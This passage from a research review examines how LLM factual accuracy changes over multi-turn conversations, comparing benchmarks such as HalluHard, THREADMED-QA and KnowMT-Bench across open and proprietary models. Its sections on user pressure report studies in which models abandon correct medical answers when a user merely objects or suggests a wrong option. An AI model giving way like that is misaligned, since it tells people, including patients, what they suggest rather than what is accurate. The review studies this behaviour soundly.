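The hallucination rate rose over the three turns in law, research and medicine, and fell in coding. The size of the rise is less certain than its direction. To limit costs, the researchers scored 100 conversations per domain and five random claims per reply, so each model had at most 500 scored claims per turn in each domain. If the claims were independent and about half were hallucinated, a difference of up to six percentage points between two turns could easily be chance. In research and medicine, most models without web search also had average hallucination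 rates well above 80%, so their rates had little room to rise. The newest models in the comparison date from December 2025, so current ones may well do better.

The coding result comes from a different kind of score. The judge reads the whole reply, because a function that looks invented may be defined elsewhere in the code, and fails the reply if it finds even one non-existent package, installation command or function. Fan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the way these conversations develop, with a user first asking for a whole program and then for a fix to one function. The scoring may add to the effect, because shorter code has fewer chances to fail even if the model is no more reliable per call. If each function call had a 2% chance of being invented, a reply with 30 calls would fail 45% of the time and a reply with 10 calls 18% of the time.

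### Real patients' follow-up questions

Munnangi and Savage (2026), in *THREADMED-QA*, used real follow-up questions. They collected conversations from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified medical professionals answer the public's questions, and kept those in which every question had received an answer. They tested five models on 238 of these threads, which contain 948 questions. Each model answered the patient's questions in order, with its own previous replies included in the conversation history.

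GPT-4o graded each reply against the physician's. For full marks, a reply had to match the physician's explanation, recommended next steps and level of urgency, include any warnings the physician gave, and contain no factual errors. A relevant reply that lacked one of these elements, such as a warning sign, got half marks. A reply got zero if it missed the question or contained a potentially harmful error. The scores therefore measure agreement with a physician, including coverage, rather than the percentage of claims that are supported, so a reply in which every claim is true can still score 50 out of 100.

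| Model | 1st question | 2nd | 3rd | 4th to 6th | 7th or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 61.4 | 60.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 51.9 | 47.3 | 46.4 | 43.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 51.8 | 50.2 | 52.6 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 44.7 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 47.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.5 | 40.1 | 41.0 | 43.8 |

All five models scored significantly lower on the third question than on the first. At least two-thirds of each model's drop had happened by the second question. Accuracy in GPT-4o's biographies followed a similar pattern, dropping after the first sentence and changing little afterwards.

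The later columns are weaker evidence. All 238 threads have at least three questions, so the first three columns cover the same patients. The fourth pools 210 answers from the longer threads, and the last has only 24. People who keep asking may have unusual problems or have started with an unusually clear description. The scores suggest that accuracy does not keep falling at its initial rate, but they are little evidence about conversations of ten turns or more.

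Munnangi and Savage see a trade-off in these results, since the two models with the best first answers declined the most. Those models also had the most room to fall, and GPT-5 still had the highest score at every stage. In 27.7% of its conversations, Claude Haiku gave at least one fully correct answer and at least one that scored zero, so patients could infer little about the next answer from a good first one. The figure for Llama was 8.0%, largely because it rarely gave a fully correct answer.

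### Are the later questions harder?

A patient's first post usually describes the whole problem. Follow-up posts respond to the physician's answer, which may differ from the tested model's. For example, a patient might ask about a side effect of a drug that the physician recommended but that was not in the model's answer.

Munnangi and Savage reran the conversations with the physicians' real replies in place of the model's earlier ones, to separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the model's own mistakes. If those mistakes had caused most of the decline, this should have removed most of it. Instead, three models scored even lower on the third question, with GPT-5 falling from 59.0 to 50.0, GPT-4o from 50.2 to 45.4 and Llama from 40.1 to 35.7. Claude Haiku rose from 47.3 to 50.8, recovering less than a sixth of the 25 points it had lost. Gemini rose by about three points, which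 was not significant.

Munnangi and Savage conclude that follow-up questions are intrinsically harder and that this accounts for most of the decline. The experiment is good evidence that the models' own errors are not the main cause, but weaker evidence that difficulty is, because swapping in the physicians' replies changed more than accuracy. The physicians' replies averaged 62 words, and the models' between 227 and 386. A model that sees short replies may write a short one itself and leave out a warning that the judge requires. Its own earlier replies may also have contained explanations it could build on.

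Follow-ups may also be "harder" in the sense that a physician's reply is harder to match. Some follow-ups are little more than thanks, and a physician may respond with advice about when to seek urgent care. A model that only acknowledges the thanks then scores badly without having said anything false.

The same doubt applies to another of their findings. After a reply that scored zero, GPT-5's next reply also scored zero 38.6% of the time, compared with 6.3% after a fully correct reply. The ratio between these two rates was 1.9 to 4.2 for the other models. Munnangi and Savage interpret this as errors spreading through the conversation, but some threads are harder than others, and a model will tend to fail repeatedly on those whatever it said before. Computing the same ratio in the runs with physicians' replies would help to settle this, because the model never sees its own earlier mistakes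 in those runs. If the ratio stayed as high, the spread of errors could not explain it.

HalluHard has no equivalent of the run with physicians' replies. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise in law, research and medicine to models building on their earlier mistakes, and some false citations do reappear in later turns. But their instructions for follow-ups could also produce a rise. In law, they told the second model to ask something "specific and focused on legal precedents, cases, or principles". A model can use a well-known general rule to answer an opening question about whether a witness's testimony is admissible, but a follow-up about precedents calls for particular cases, which give it more details to get wrong. In research and medicine, the opening questions also came from documents that the researchers had selected, while follow-ups could go beyond them.

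The fall in the error rate for coding makes this explanation more plausible. Fan and colleagues accept that narrower tasks lowered it. If a change in the questions can outweigh any build-up of errors in coding, the opposite change could explain at least part of the rise in the other domains.

The two studies also differ in their follow-up questions. In HalluHard, each follow-up depends on the tested model's previous answer, so the second and third questions differ between models. A model that gives a detailed first answer may get more detailed follow-ups. The patients' questions are the same for every model, which makes comparisons between models fairer, but they fit the models' replies less well.

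The direct solution is to ask the same question at different points in a conversation. Experimenters could rewrite each follow-up so that it makes sense on its own, ask it at the start of a new conversation, and compare the answer with the one from the original conversation. They could also keep the final question fixed and vary the conversation before it, as the benchmark KnowMT-Bench does.

### When one fabrication counts more than once

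A score can also fall from turn to turn because of how researchers add up the errors. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a user asks a model to answer in a role, such as a cardiologist. They took tasks from real chat logs, prepared versions with and without the role, and had a model play the user for up to five turns.

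For "non-fabrication", one of the study's measures, a judge model uses a checklist to decide whether a reply asserts concrete details, such as statistics, citations, web addresses and named organisations, without support in the prompt or the conversation. The judge does not look anything up, so a correct statistic with no stated source can fail. When the largest model was given a role, unsupported statistics made up about a third of its failures, and named people or institutions about a quarter.

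The scores of the four Qwen3.5 models in the turn-by-turn analysis fell 7.1 to 8.3 percentage points on this measure from the first turn to the second. They changed less regularly after that and had not returned to their starting level by the fifth turn.

However, Ji and colleagues did not score the second reply on its own. At each turn, the judge read the entire dialogue up to that point. An invented statistic in the first reply could therefore lower the score at every later turn, even if the model never repeated it. Suppose that each reply has a probability $q$ of failing a given checklist item, and that one failure anywhere in the dialogue is enough to fail the item. The expected pass rate after $t$ turns is then

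$$S_t = (1-q)^t.$$

With $q$ at 8%, the pass rate is 92.0% after one turn, 84.6% after two and 77.9% after three. The first drop, 7.4 points, is about as large as the drops in the study, even though the model in this example is equally reliable at every turn.

The reading is the opposite if the judge in effect averages over the replies. The score after two turns is then halfway between the scores of the two replies, so an eight-point drop would mean that the second reply was 16 points worse than the first. The published curves do not show which rule is closer to what the judge did, but the judge probably did not apply the strict rule consistently. That rule would produce further drops of six or seven points at the third and fourth turns, which fits poorly with the irregular scores after the second turn.

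Length also complicates the measure. The Qwen models wrote about 750 to 940 words per reply, so by the fifth turn the judge was reading close to 4,000 words or more, using a checklist based only on the first question. Human annotators agreed only moderately with the judge about unsupported details, and Ji and colleagues treat the measure as an indication of direction. It shows that unsupported details from early turns usually remain uncorrected, which matters to users who rely on the whole conversation, but it cannot show that the models fabricate more often as the conversation goes on.

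### Checking each turn separately

Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, propose a way to score one reply at a time and still use the earlier conversation. It applies to systems that receive a reference document for each reply, so it measures faithfulness to a document. An evaluating model goes through the conversation in order:

1. It reads the dialogue so far and splits the current reply into self-contained claims.
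2. It checks each claim against the reference document and against a running list of claims from earlier turns.
3. It sorts the claims that fail into four groups: contradicted, lacking evidence, subjective, and statements that the assistant does not know or will not answer.
4. It adds the verified and subjective claims to the running list and moves on to the next reply.

Under this method, an invented statistic in the first reply counts against only that reply, unless the model repeats it. If the model repeats it in the third reply, it counts as an error there too, because unsupported claims are never added to the list. A per-turn error rate computed this way would include new and repeated errors but not old ones that merely remain in the transcript.

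The four groups also matter when comparing turns, because FActScore counts opinions as unsupported. If a larger share of the claims in later turns were opinions, those turns would score lower even if the model got no more facts wrong. When human annotators labelled 888 claims from 140 conversations, they classed 227 as subjective and only 8 as contradicted.

Lewis and colleagues tested which parts of the method help, using DeepSeek-V3 as the evaluator on conversations with human labels for each reply. The full method identified unsupported replies with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 63.8% for FActScore. Accuracy fell to 77.2% when they left the earlier dialogue out of the first step, but did not change when they removed the running list. The earlier dialogue was therefore useful mainly for working out the claims in a reply. The list helps in rarer cases, such as a conversation in which the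 assistant mentioned again that people called Elvis Presley the king of rock and roll, when the current document covered only Michael Jackson.

The list is more useful for catching a model that contradicts itself, but it is not enough. In a separate test, half of 500 dialogues contained a reply that contradicted an earlier one. The standard method with GPT-5 as the evaluator caught 15.2% of the contradictions. When Lewis and colleagues also gave the evaluator the full dialogue during checking, it caught 86.4%. With DeepSeek-V3, the share rose from 21.2% to 61.2%, then fell to 33.6% when they removed the list. Checking claims in isolation often misses a contradiction. If an assistant mentions a brother outside town in one reply and a brother in the city in another, the claims could be about two different brothers. The evaluator needs the conversation to see that there is only one.

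## Why do conversations make models less accurate?

A conversation reduces accuracy most when it contains false information relevant to the next question, whether the model wrote it or the user suggested it. Extra text alone mostly makes replies wordier. When researchers asked 13 models the same questions with and without earlier turns, 12 scored lower with the earlier turns, mainly because their replies contained more material beyond the facts the question called for.

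### The same question with and without a conversation

Follow-up questions are often harder than opening ones, so a fair test uses the same final question with and without a preceding conversation. *KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this with 300 questions on finance, 300 on law and 201 on medicine. In the conversation version, one to four earlier questions come first, and the model's own answers to them stay in the conversation. In one example, the user asks how vehicle taxation in the United Kingdom has changed over the past century, then what the current policies are, and finally which two additional documents people need when taxing a vehicle in Northern Ireland.

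Every question has a reference answer and a list of required facts, between five and six on average. An automatic judge counts how many of these facts the reply covers and decides whether the reference answer supports, contradicts or does not mention each claim in the reply. "Factual F1" is the harmonic mean of the share of required facts that the reply covers and the share of its claims that the reference answer supports.

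This score penalises true claims that the reference answer leaves out. Suppose a question has six required facts, and a reply makes ten claims, two of which are supported and cover two of those facts. Its factual F1 is 25%. If the model adds four true claims that the reference answer does not mention, the score falls to 20%. The reference answers average only 75 words, which is probably a large part of why even the best model scored below 30%.

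The table shows eight of the models. Each cell gives the percentage for the question asked alone, then in conversation.

| Model | Factual F1 | Required facts covered | Claims supported | Claims contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.0 → 28.1 | 41.9 → 42.6 | 32.2 → 29.2 | 3.5 → 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.2 → 27.9 | 57.4 → 55.4 | 24.3 → 24.1 | 3.4 → 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.3 → 19.5 | 49.0 → 48.9 | 21.0 → 15.8 | 3.9 → 4.0 |
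| Qwen-2.5-72B | 24.3 → 20.3 | 43.5 → 44.3 | 22.9 → 17.8 | 3.5 → 3.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.1 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 41.1 | 23.9 → 20.5 | 5.0 → 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4 → 22.1 | 57.0 → 51.7 | 18.1 → 17.7 | 3.3 → 4.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.9 → 17.7 | 34.3 → 36.3 | 20.9 → 16.2 | 4.7 → 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4 → 18.7 | 33.3 → 35.3 | 20.6 → 19.1 | 12.0 → 7.1 |

Factual F1 fell for 12 of the 13 models, and nine of those drops were statistically significant. The size of the drop depends partly on which model is the judge. When Chen and colleagues replaced their usual judge, a Qwen model, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o's own drop shrank from 0.9 points to 0.2, while DeepSeek-V3's stayed close to five points.

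In the other columns, coverage of the required facts rose for eight of the 13 models and barely changed on average. The share of claims that the reference answer supports fell for all 13, but the share it contradicts changed little for most of them. Most of the drop in score therefore comes from additional claims that the reference answer does not mention. Some of these may be false, but this scoring cannot identify them.

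There is also some evidence of real errors, since the share of required facts that a reply contradicted rose for 12 of the 13 models, and by 1.1 percentage points on average across all 13. Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the clearest loss, since it covered fewer of the required facts and contradicted the reference answer more often. Chen and colleagues capped each reply at 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), so part of Gemini's lost coverage could come from replies being cut off.

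### Length, noise and errors in the conversation

To test the effect of conversation length, Chen and colleagues had Qwen-2.5-7B answer the final question with varying amounts of the earlier conversation. When given more of the conversation, the model used more words per correct fact. Factual F1 fell only slightly, and contradictions showed no clear trend. This fits the earlier result for GPT-4o's career sections.

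For 100 finance questions, they then replaced Qwen-2.5-7B's replies to the earlier questions with correct answers that people had researched and written. The final question stayed the same. The model scored higher than it had with its own replies or with the question alone. It contradicted the reference answer less and used fewer words per correct fact.

The physicians' replies in the patient study had the opposite effect on three of five models, perhaps because the two studies scored answers differently. If short replies in the conversation lead a model to write briefly, that raises its factual F1 but could lower its score in the patient study. The human-written finance answers may also have contained facts that helped with the final question. So the finance experiment shows that a conversation need not lower accuracy, but it does not isolate the effect of removing errors.

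A test with planted errors comes closer to doing so. Chen and colleagues selected 85 questions that GPT-4o answered well on its own, with a factual F1 of at least 60% and no contradictions. They then rewrote the previous turn in three ways:

- correct information unrelated to the question
- false information unrelated to the question
- false information related to the question

Factual F1 fell further with each version in this order, and contradictions rose. Related errors did by far the most damage and made the replies wordier.

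The researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had done unusually well, so almost any change to the prompt would probably have lowered its average. The comparison with its original score therefore exaggerates the harm. Comparisons between the three versions are more reliable because all three use the same questions.

Unrelated text can sometimes raise a model's factual F1. When Chen and colleagues put an unrelated question at the start of each conversation, Qwen-2.5-7B's score rose from 17.7% to 20.5%, but its contradictions also increased. Chen and colleagues suggest that the interruption makes the model less cautious, so it states more facts and makes more errors. Pasting the whole conversation into a single message also produced a higher factual F1 than asking the question alone, but contradictions increased.

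Swapping earlier replies between models gives further evidence that the quality of those replies matters. Qwen-2.5-7B did better on both measures when the conversation contained GPT-4o's replies instead of its own. GPT-4o covered more facts when given Qwen's replies, but it also made many more false statements.

In conversations with unaltered replies, the factual F1 of the earlier answers correlated with that of the final answer at 0.36, which corresponds to about 13% of the variation in the final scores. As in the patient study, some of this correlation could come from harder subjects rather than from the earlier answers. The planted errors are better evidence of causation because the final question stays the same.

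### Do false statements carry over?

A model may repeat an earlier mistake. Fan and colleagues counted how many false references from a model's first reply reappeared later in HalluHard's three-turn conversations about research papers. Across the seven models they examined, 137 of 1,860 false references reappeared (about 7%), with shares ranging from 3.7% for DeepSeek-Reasoner to 20.5% for GPT-5.2.

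Copied references therefore cannot explain much of the high error rate in later turns. Some repeated references may not even be copied, since a model that wrongly associates a title with an author may produce the same false reference in a new conversation. Asking the follow-up question without the earlier turns would show how often this happens. Early errors could also cause later ones without being repeated word for word, for example if the model bases a new claim on a false premise.

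### Why an early error matters more in some experiments

Planting a false date of birth at the start of GPT-4o's biographies hardly affected the rest of the text, but the related errors in KnowMT-Bench made the model's answers much less accurate. Both experiments used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a difference between models cannot explain the different results.

The manipulations were very different, though. In the biographies, few of the scored claims depended on the false date. KnowMT-Bench altered the preceding turn to make it wrong about something related to the question, then scored the reply against a handful of facts on the same subject, so a larger share of the scored facts could conflict with the false text.

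An error's relevance to the later question seems to matter more than the boundary between turns. When Chen and colleagues repeated the planted-error test with the whole conversation pasted into one message, related errors still did the most damage. Relevance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in the SimpleQA experiment later claims did depend on the error, yet correcting it helped no more than inserting a different one. The boundary could also matter, since a model might treat its previous reply as settled once the user has moved on without objecting. A direct test would place the same false passage either in an earlier turn or at the start of the current answer, then ask for the same facts.

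Conversations can also fail because a user reveals a task piece by piece and the model settles on an interpretation too early. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem but measures whether models complete tasks, not whether evidence supports their claims.

### When the user suggests a wrong answer

The users in KnowMT-Bench never disagree with the model, but real users often propose their own explanations, which can be wrong. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice medical questions, using two sets of exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA, and a set of difficult clinical cases published in the JAMA journals.

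The model first chooses between the correct answer and one wrong option. If it chooses correctly, the user presents another wrong option and asks whether it will keep its answer or switch. This continues until the model switches or the wrong options run out. A question counts as correct only if the model keeps the right answer throughout. The researchers compared this with showing all the options at once.

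On MedQA, average accuracy across 17 models was 57.4% when they saw all the options together and 41.0% when the options arrived one at a time. The differences between models were very large:

| Model | MedQA, all at once | MedQA, one at a time | JAMA cases, all at once | JAMA cases, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 89.8% | 78.5% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 80.0% | 69.2% | 52.5% |
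| Llama-3.1-70B | 73.6% | 56.3% | 67.2% | 37.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 72.4% | 70.8% | 61.3% | 60.2% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 70.2% | 5.9% | 60.7% | 12.8% |

The result for Qwen-3-32B looks suspicious. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models finished at almost exactly the same levels as it did, about 6% on MedQA and 13% on the other two sets. Tossing a coin at every turn would leave 6.3% of answers intact after four turns and 12.5% after three. In a separate test, these models also switched to both correct and incorrect suggestions about half the time. They may have been unable to follow the format, or the software may have misread their replies. Without these three models, the average fall on MedQA is about 7.5 points instead of 16.4.

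Guo and colleagues also removed the correct option and made "None of the above" the right answer. GPT-5.2 kept that answer through every wrong suggestion on 69.5% of MedQA questions, and GPT-4o did so on 41.0%. Guo and colleagues report that accuracy fell by an average of 32.4 points compared with showing the options together. The size of that fall is unreliable because their table for this test repeats the accuracy figures from the ordinary questions as the starting point.

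In a two-turn version, the model first answered "None of the above" correctly, and the user then suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. On MedQA, the models accepted correct suggestions 65.7% of the time on average and wrong ones 36.3%. This 29-point gap means the content of the suggestion made a difference, although Guo and colleagues describe most models as tending towards "blind switching". GPT-5.2 accepted 93.1% of correct suggestions and 4.2% of wrong ones. On the harder JAMA cases, it accepted 20.1% of wrong suggestions and GPT-4o accepted 53.0%.

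Guo and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences causes this readiness to switch. They tested only instruction-tuned models, so their results cannot show whether base models behave differently.

### Where giving way to users comes from

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after post-training. "Sycophancy" here means changing a correct answer because the user suggests a wrong one. They tested 13 checkpoints from five open model families (OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral). The main models have seven or eight billion parameters, and all the questions are multiple-choice.

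Models differ in how strongly they favour an answer before the user says anything, which makes simple switching rates misleading. Yao and colleagues therefore read the probability that the model gives to each option. If $a$ is the model's own answer and $x$ is the option that the user names, the model's lead is

$$\text{lead} = \log p(a) - \log p(x).$$

The "push" is how much of this lead disappears after the user's message. The model can switch to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. If the probabilities are 90% for its own answer and 5% for the other, the lead is about 2.9. If the message changes them to 60% and 30%, the lead falls to about 0.7. The push is then 2.2, which is too small to change the answer. The researchers sorted questions by the size of the lead so they could compare questions with similar leads.

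Even before post-training, base models moved towards the option named in a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B" when it came before the question. They also gave more weight to a professor's suggestion than to one from a stranger described as usually wrong. Post-training often increased these differences but left the ranking of sources mostly unchanged.

The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered. The user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or suggesting another answer. The three base models that could be tested gave up at most about 20% of their correct answers at nearly every size of lead, and almost none where the lead was largest. Post-trained models gave up more than half of their correct answers where the lead was small, and still gave up between 6% and 52%, depending on the model, where it was largest.

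Naming a wrong answer had a stronger effect. Post-trained models switched on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly when "I think the answer is B" came as a reply to their answer, and on 12% to 52% when it came before the question. For most of these models, a large lead did little to prevent switching in conversation. The released Qwen 2.5 model was an exception, switching on only about a quarter of the questions with the largest leads.

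This is fairly strong evidence that post-training adds the habit of dropping an answer when a user merely objects. The evidence is less clear when the user names an alternative answer, because Llama 3.1's base model switched about half the time, however large its lead was. Base models also aren't trained to hold conversations, so one might repeat its earlier letter because that is a likely continuation of the text, with the objection having little influence. OLMo 2's base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn, so the researchers left it out.

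After supervised fine-tuning, models already tend to abandon their answers when challenged. In the Tülu 3 family, the checkpoint from that stage abandoned the most answers and DPO reduced the number, while in OLMo 2 the number grew at each stage. Other studies reviewed by Yao and colleagues differ on where the tendency originates. Genadi and colleagues (2026) found that base models with three to four billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time after a simple challenge, whereas Blank and colleagues (2026) found that the tendency grew mainly during preference training. The details of the training data seem to matter more than the training stage.

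### Does single-turn training data contribute?

Open post-training datasets consist mostly of single questions and answers, which might leave models poorly prepared for conversations. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TURNWISE* with the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3. Their benchmark gives a model a self-contained request at the end of a conversation of up to eight user turns. GPT-4.1 then picks the better of two replies, this one and the same model's reply to the request on its own. A score of 50% would mean the conversation made no difference on average.

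A judge preferred OLMo 3's replies 30.1% of the time after supervised fine-tuning. Further training with 10,000 artificial conversations raised this preference score to 42.9%, but the score does not measure factual accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the model's score fell from 66.7% to 61.4%. Adding the conversations during DPO instead raised the preference score from 35.0% to 41.2% and left the MMLU score almost unchanged.

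Another of their experiments suggests that the number of turns in the training data explains only part of the improvement. They took a similar set of conversations, some with both sides written by a model, and cut each one down to a single turn. Supervised fine-tuning on the shortened set raised the preference score to 40.2%, compared with 41.9% for the full conversations. Single-turn examples alone therefore produced about six-sevenths of the gain, perhaps because the model had received more chat data from strong models. With DPO, the shortened set produced about two-thirds of the gain.

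The experiments give some reason to include conversations in training, but little evidence that leaving them out causes factual errors. Measuring factual F1 on KnowMT-Bench before and after the same training would test this directly.

### Retrieval and selecting from the history

Chen and colleagues found that looking up documents helped far more than any change to the conversation. Without retrieval, Qwen-2.5-7B's factual F1 was 19.9% for questions asked alone and 17.7% in conversation. When the system searched for documents using only the final question, the scores rose to 40.8% alone and 40.2% in conversation. Searching at every turn, using that turn's question, raised the conversation score to 41.0%, slightly above the 40.8% for questions asked alone.

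Using the whole conversation as the search query worked less well, possibly because earlier topics brought in less relevant documents. The score was 39.7% when the system searched once at the end and 37.8% when it searched at every turn. All these results come from favourable conditions, because the researchers built the document collection from the references for the benchmark's own questions, so it should have contained the needed evidence. Most of the improvement also appeared without any conversation, so retrieval mainly supplied missing knowledge. Searching at every turn added less than a point to the gain from a single search.

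Qwen-2.5-32B's factual F1 fell from 22.9% to 22.1% in conversation. Among the methods tested without retrieval, telling the model to rely mainly on its internal knowledge did not help. Asking it to revise its answer reduced contradictions slightly but lowered factual F1 to 19.8%. Selecting the relevant parts of the conversation before answering raised the score to 24.1%, and summarising the conversation worked about as well.

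Selection also reduced the average number of tokens per correct fact from 434 to 319. It did not reduce contradictions, which were 3.1% with the full conversation and 3.2% with the selected parts on the benchmark's combined measure. Selection therefore seems to have helped by keeping replies focused on the question, but these results do not show that it prevented false statements.

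## How do fully open, open-weight and proprietary models compare?

On HalluHard, a set of difficult questions from early 2026, the best proprietary models had lower hallucination rates than any open-weight model, but the smallest proprietary models did no better than the open-weight ones. HalluHard includes no fully open models. The tests that do include them leave out proprietary models, and on those tests fully open models mostly score below open-weight models of similar size. Differences within each group are often larger than differences between groups. Model size, web search and how often a model declines to answer explain some of these differences.

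### Proprietary and open-weight models on HalluHard

Fan and colleagues tested 15 model versions without web search. The figures below are averages over three turns. They show the percentage of checked claims that failed or, for coding, the percentage of whole replies that failed.

| Model | Weights | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Proprietary | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
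| GPT-5.2 | Proprietary | 46.4 | 79.4 | 72.7 | 36.8 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Proprietary | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Proprietary | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5-thinking | Proprietary | 46.9 | 87.3 | 83.8 | 41.2 | 64.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Proprietary | 51.8 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 37.2 | 65.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Proprietary | 52.0 | 88.6 | 89.0 | 48.3 | 69.5 |
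| GPT-5 | Proprietary | 52.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Open | 56.4 | 90.1 | 89.0 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | Proprietary | 63.5 | 92.6 | 92.7 | 54.7 | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Open | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 | 76.8 |
| GLM-4.7-thinking | Open | 67.7 | 90.7 | 90.9 | 59.2 | 77.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Proprietary | 67.1 | 92.9 | 95.7 | 62.5 | 79.5 |
| Kimi-K2-thinking | Open | 70.0 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 61.8 | 80.1 |
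| GPT-5-nano | Proprietary | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 | 85.1 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-Reasoner are about 17 points apart on average, but nearly three-quarters of that gap comes from coding, so the average makes it look more general than it is. On the other three subjects, DeepSeek-Chat averages 78.5% and GPT-5 without thinking 78.9%, so an open-weight model and a large proprietary one from the same year were nearly level. The high rates in research and medicine also limit how much the models can differ.

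The coding gap is real, but its size depends on how long the replies are. If every reply contained 20 function calls, Opus's failure rate of 25.7% would mean that it invented about 1.5% of its calls, and DeepSeek-Reasoner's rate of 74.6% would mean that it invented about 6.6%. Coding failures are counted per reply and failures elsewhere per claim, so averaging them gives coding more influence than its share of the questions suggests.

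Small gaps in the table mean little. Fan and colleagues ran GLM-4.7 at three temperature settings, which control how random a model's word choices are. Its average stayed between 77.1% and 77.5%, but its law score ranged from 64.6% to 69.4%. DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-5-mini are 0.1 points apart and could easily swap places in another run. GPT-5-mini also wrote the research and medical questions and served as the judge, which could favour OpenAI's models, although its tenth place doesn't suggest that it did.

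Companies publish their own hallucination rates, which can differ greatly from those measured on other benchmarks. Fan and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 report on GPT-5, which put the family's hallucination rate on LongFact at around 1%, even without web browsing. On HalluHard, rates for models in the same family range from 64.8% to 85.1%. Both results can be right, because LongFact covers well-documented topics and HalluHard requires a precise source for each claim. A company's figure is useful for comparing models only if the other models answered the same prompts and were scored by the same judge.

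### A fully open model beside an open-weight one

Becker and colleagues tested the fully open OLMo 3 7B Instruct and the open-weight Qwen 3 4B Instruct with the same evaluator, using 500 prompts from each of two sets. They also gave the two base models the same supervised fine-tuning, on 3,468 opening exchanges from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers.

| Model | WildHallucinations: refusals | Supported claims | Precision | Biography: refusals | Supported claims | Precision |
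|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 29 | 7,235 | 78.5% | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B Instruct | 85 | 8,722 | 85.9% | 243 | 6,100 | 60.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B base, OpenAssistant SFT | 6 | 7,830 | 77.9% | 3 | 5,347 | 37.3% |
| Qwen 3 4B base, OpenAssistant SFT | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |

Although Qwen is the smaller of the two released models, it was more precise than OLMo on both prompt sets and stated more supported facts. It refused 56 more of the WildHallucinations prompts than OLMo did, which could have raised its precision by removing hard subjects. These refusals probably do not explain its whole lead, because if Qwen had answered those 56 prompts at its usual length, its precision would have stayed above OLMo's unless fewer than about a quarter of the extra claims were supported. The two models refused biography prompts almost equally often, so refusals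 affect that comparison less.

With the same fine-tuning, the gap disappeared, and OLMo scored 1.3 points higher on both sets. Neither model refused more than six prompts in either set, which also makes these scores easier to compare. This suggests that the gap between the released models comes mainly from the post-training done by Alibaba and the Allen Institute, and little, if at all, from differences in the base models' factual knowledge. However, this is only one pair of models, and OLMo 3 has nearly twice as many parameters as the other. A small fine-tuning set may also not bring out all of a base model's factual knowledge.

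Becker and colleagues also note that the official Qwen model may have seen benchmark material during training, which nobody outside Alibaba can check.

### Larger fully open models

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre lead the development of Apertus, a fully open family of language models. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compares the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Apertus models with other fully open models and with open-weight ones. These comparisons mostly use tests with short or multiple-choice answers, which measure whether a model can pick out a fact but not how many false claims it makes when it writes freely.

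Apertus 1.5 8B scored 70.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. This was the best result among fully open models of its size, but it was below the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B (72.4%) and well below Qwen3.5 9B (83.7%). Among larger models, the groups overlap. The fully open K2-V2 scored 88.1%, compared with 90.5% for Gemma 4 31B, the best open-weight model, and 76.5% for Apertus 1.5 70B.

The ranking changes on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The fully open OLMo 3.1 32B scored highest among the larger models, at 68.8%, while K2-V2 scored 57.9%. Some of K2-V2's results may reflect trouble with the answer format. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it scored 54.4%, while EuroLLM 22B scored 80.0% despite being much weaker than K2-V2 on MMLU.

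Xu and colleagues measured the accuracy of claims in long answers, using part of the HalluLens benchmark, but only for their own models. Factual precision was 33.2% for Apertus 1.5 8B and 35.9% for the 70B version, up from 25.5% and 31.1% in the previous generation. The smaller model also abstained on 27.1% of prompts, up from 1.9%, so part of its gain may come from avoiding hard subjects. Its recall also rose, from 17.7% to 23.0%, so abstaining probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

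The 70B model did worse than its predecessor on the same benchmark's short-answer factual questions, answering 59.6% wrongly compared with 54.0%. Xu and colleagues used a different judge from the original benchmark's, so none of these figures can be compared with published HalluLens scores for other model families.

### How often do models guess?

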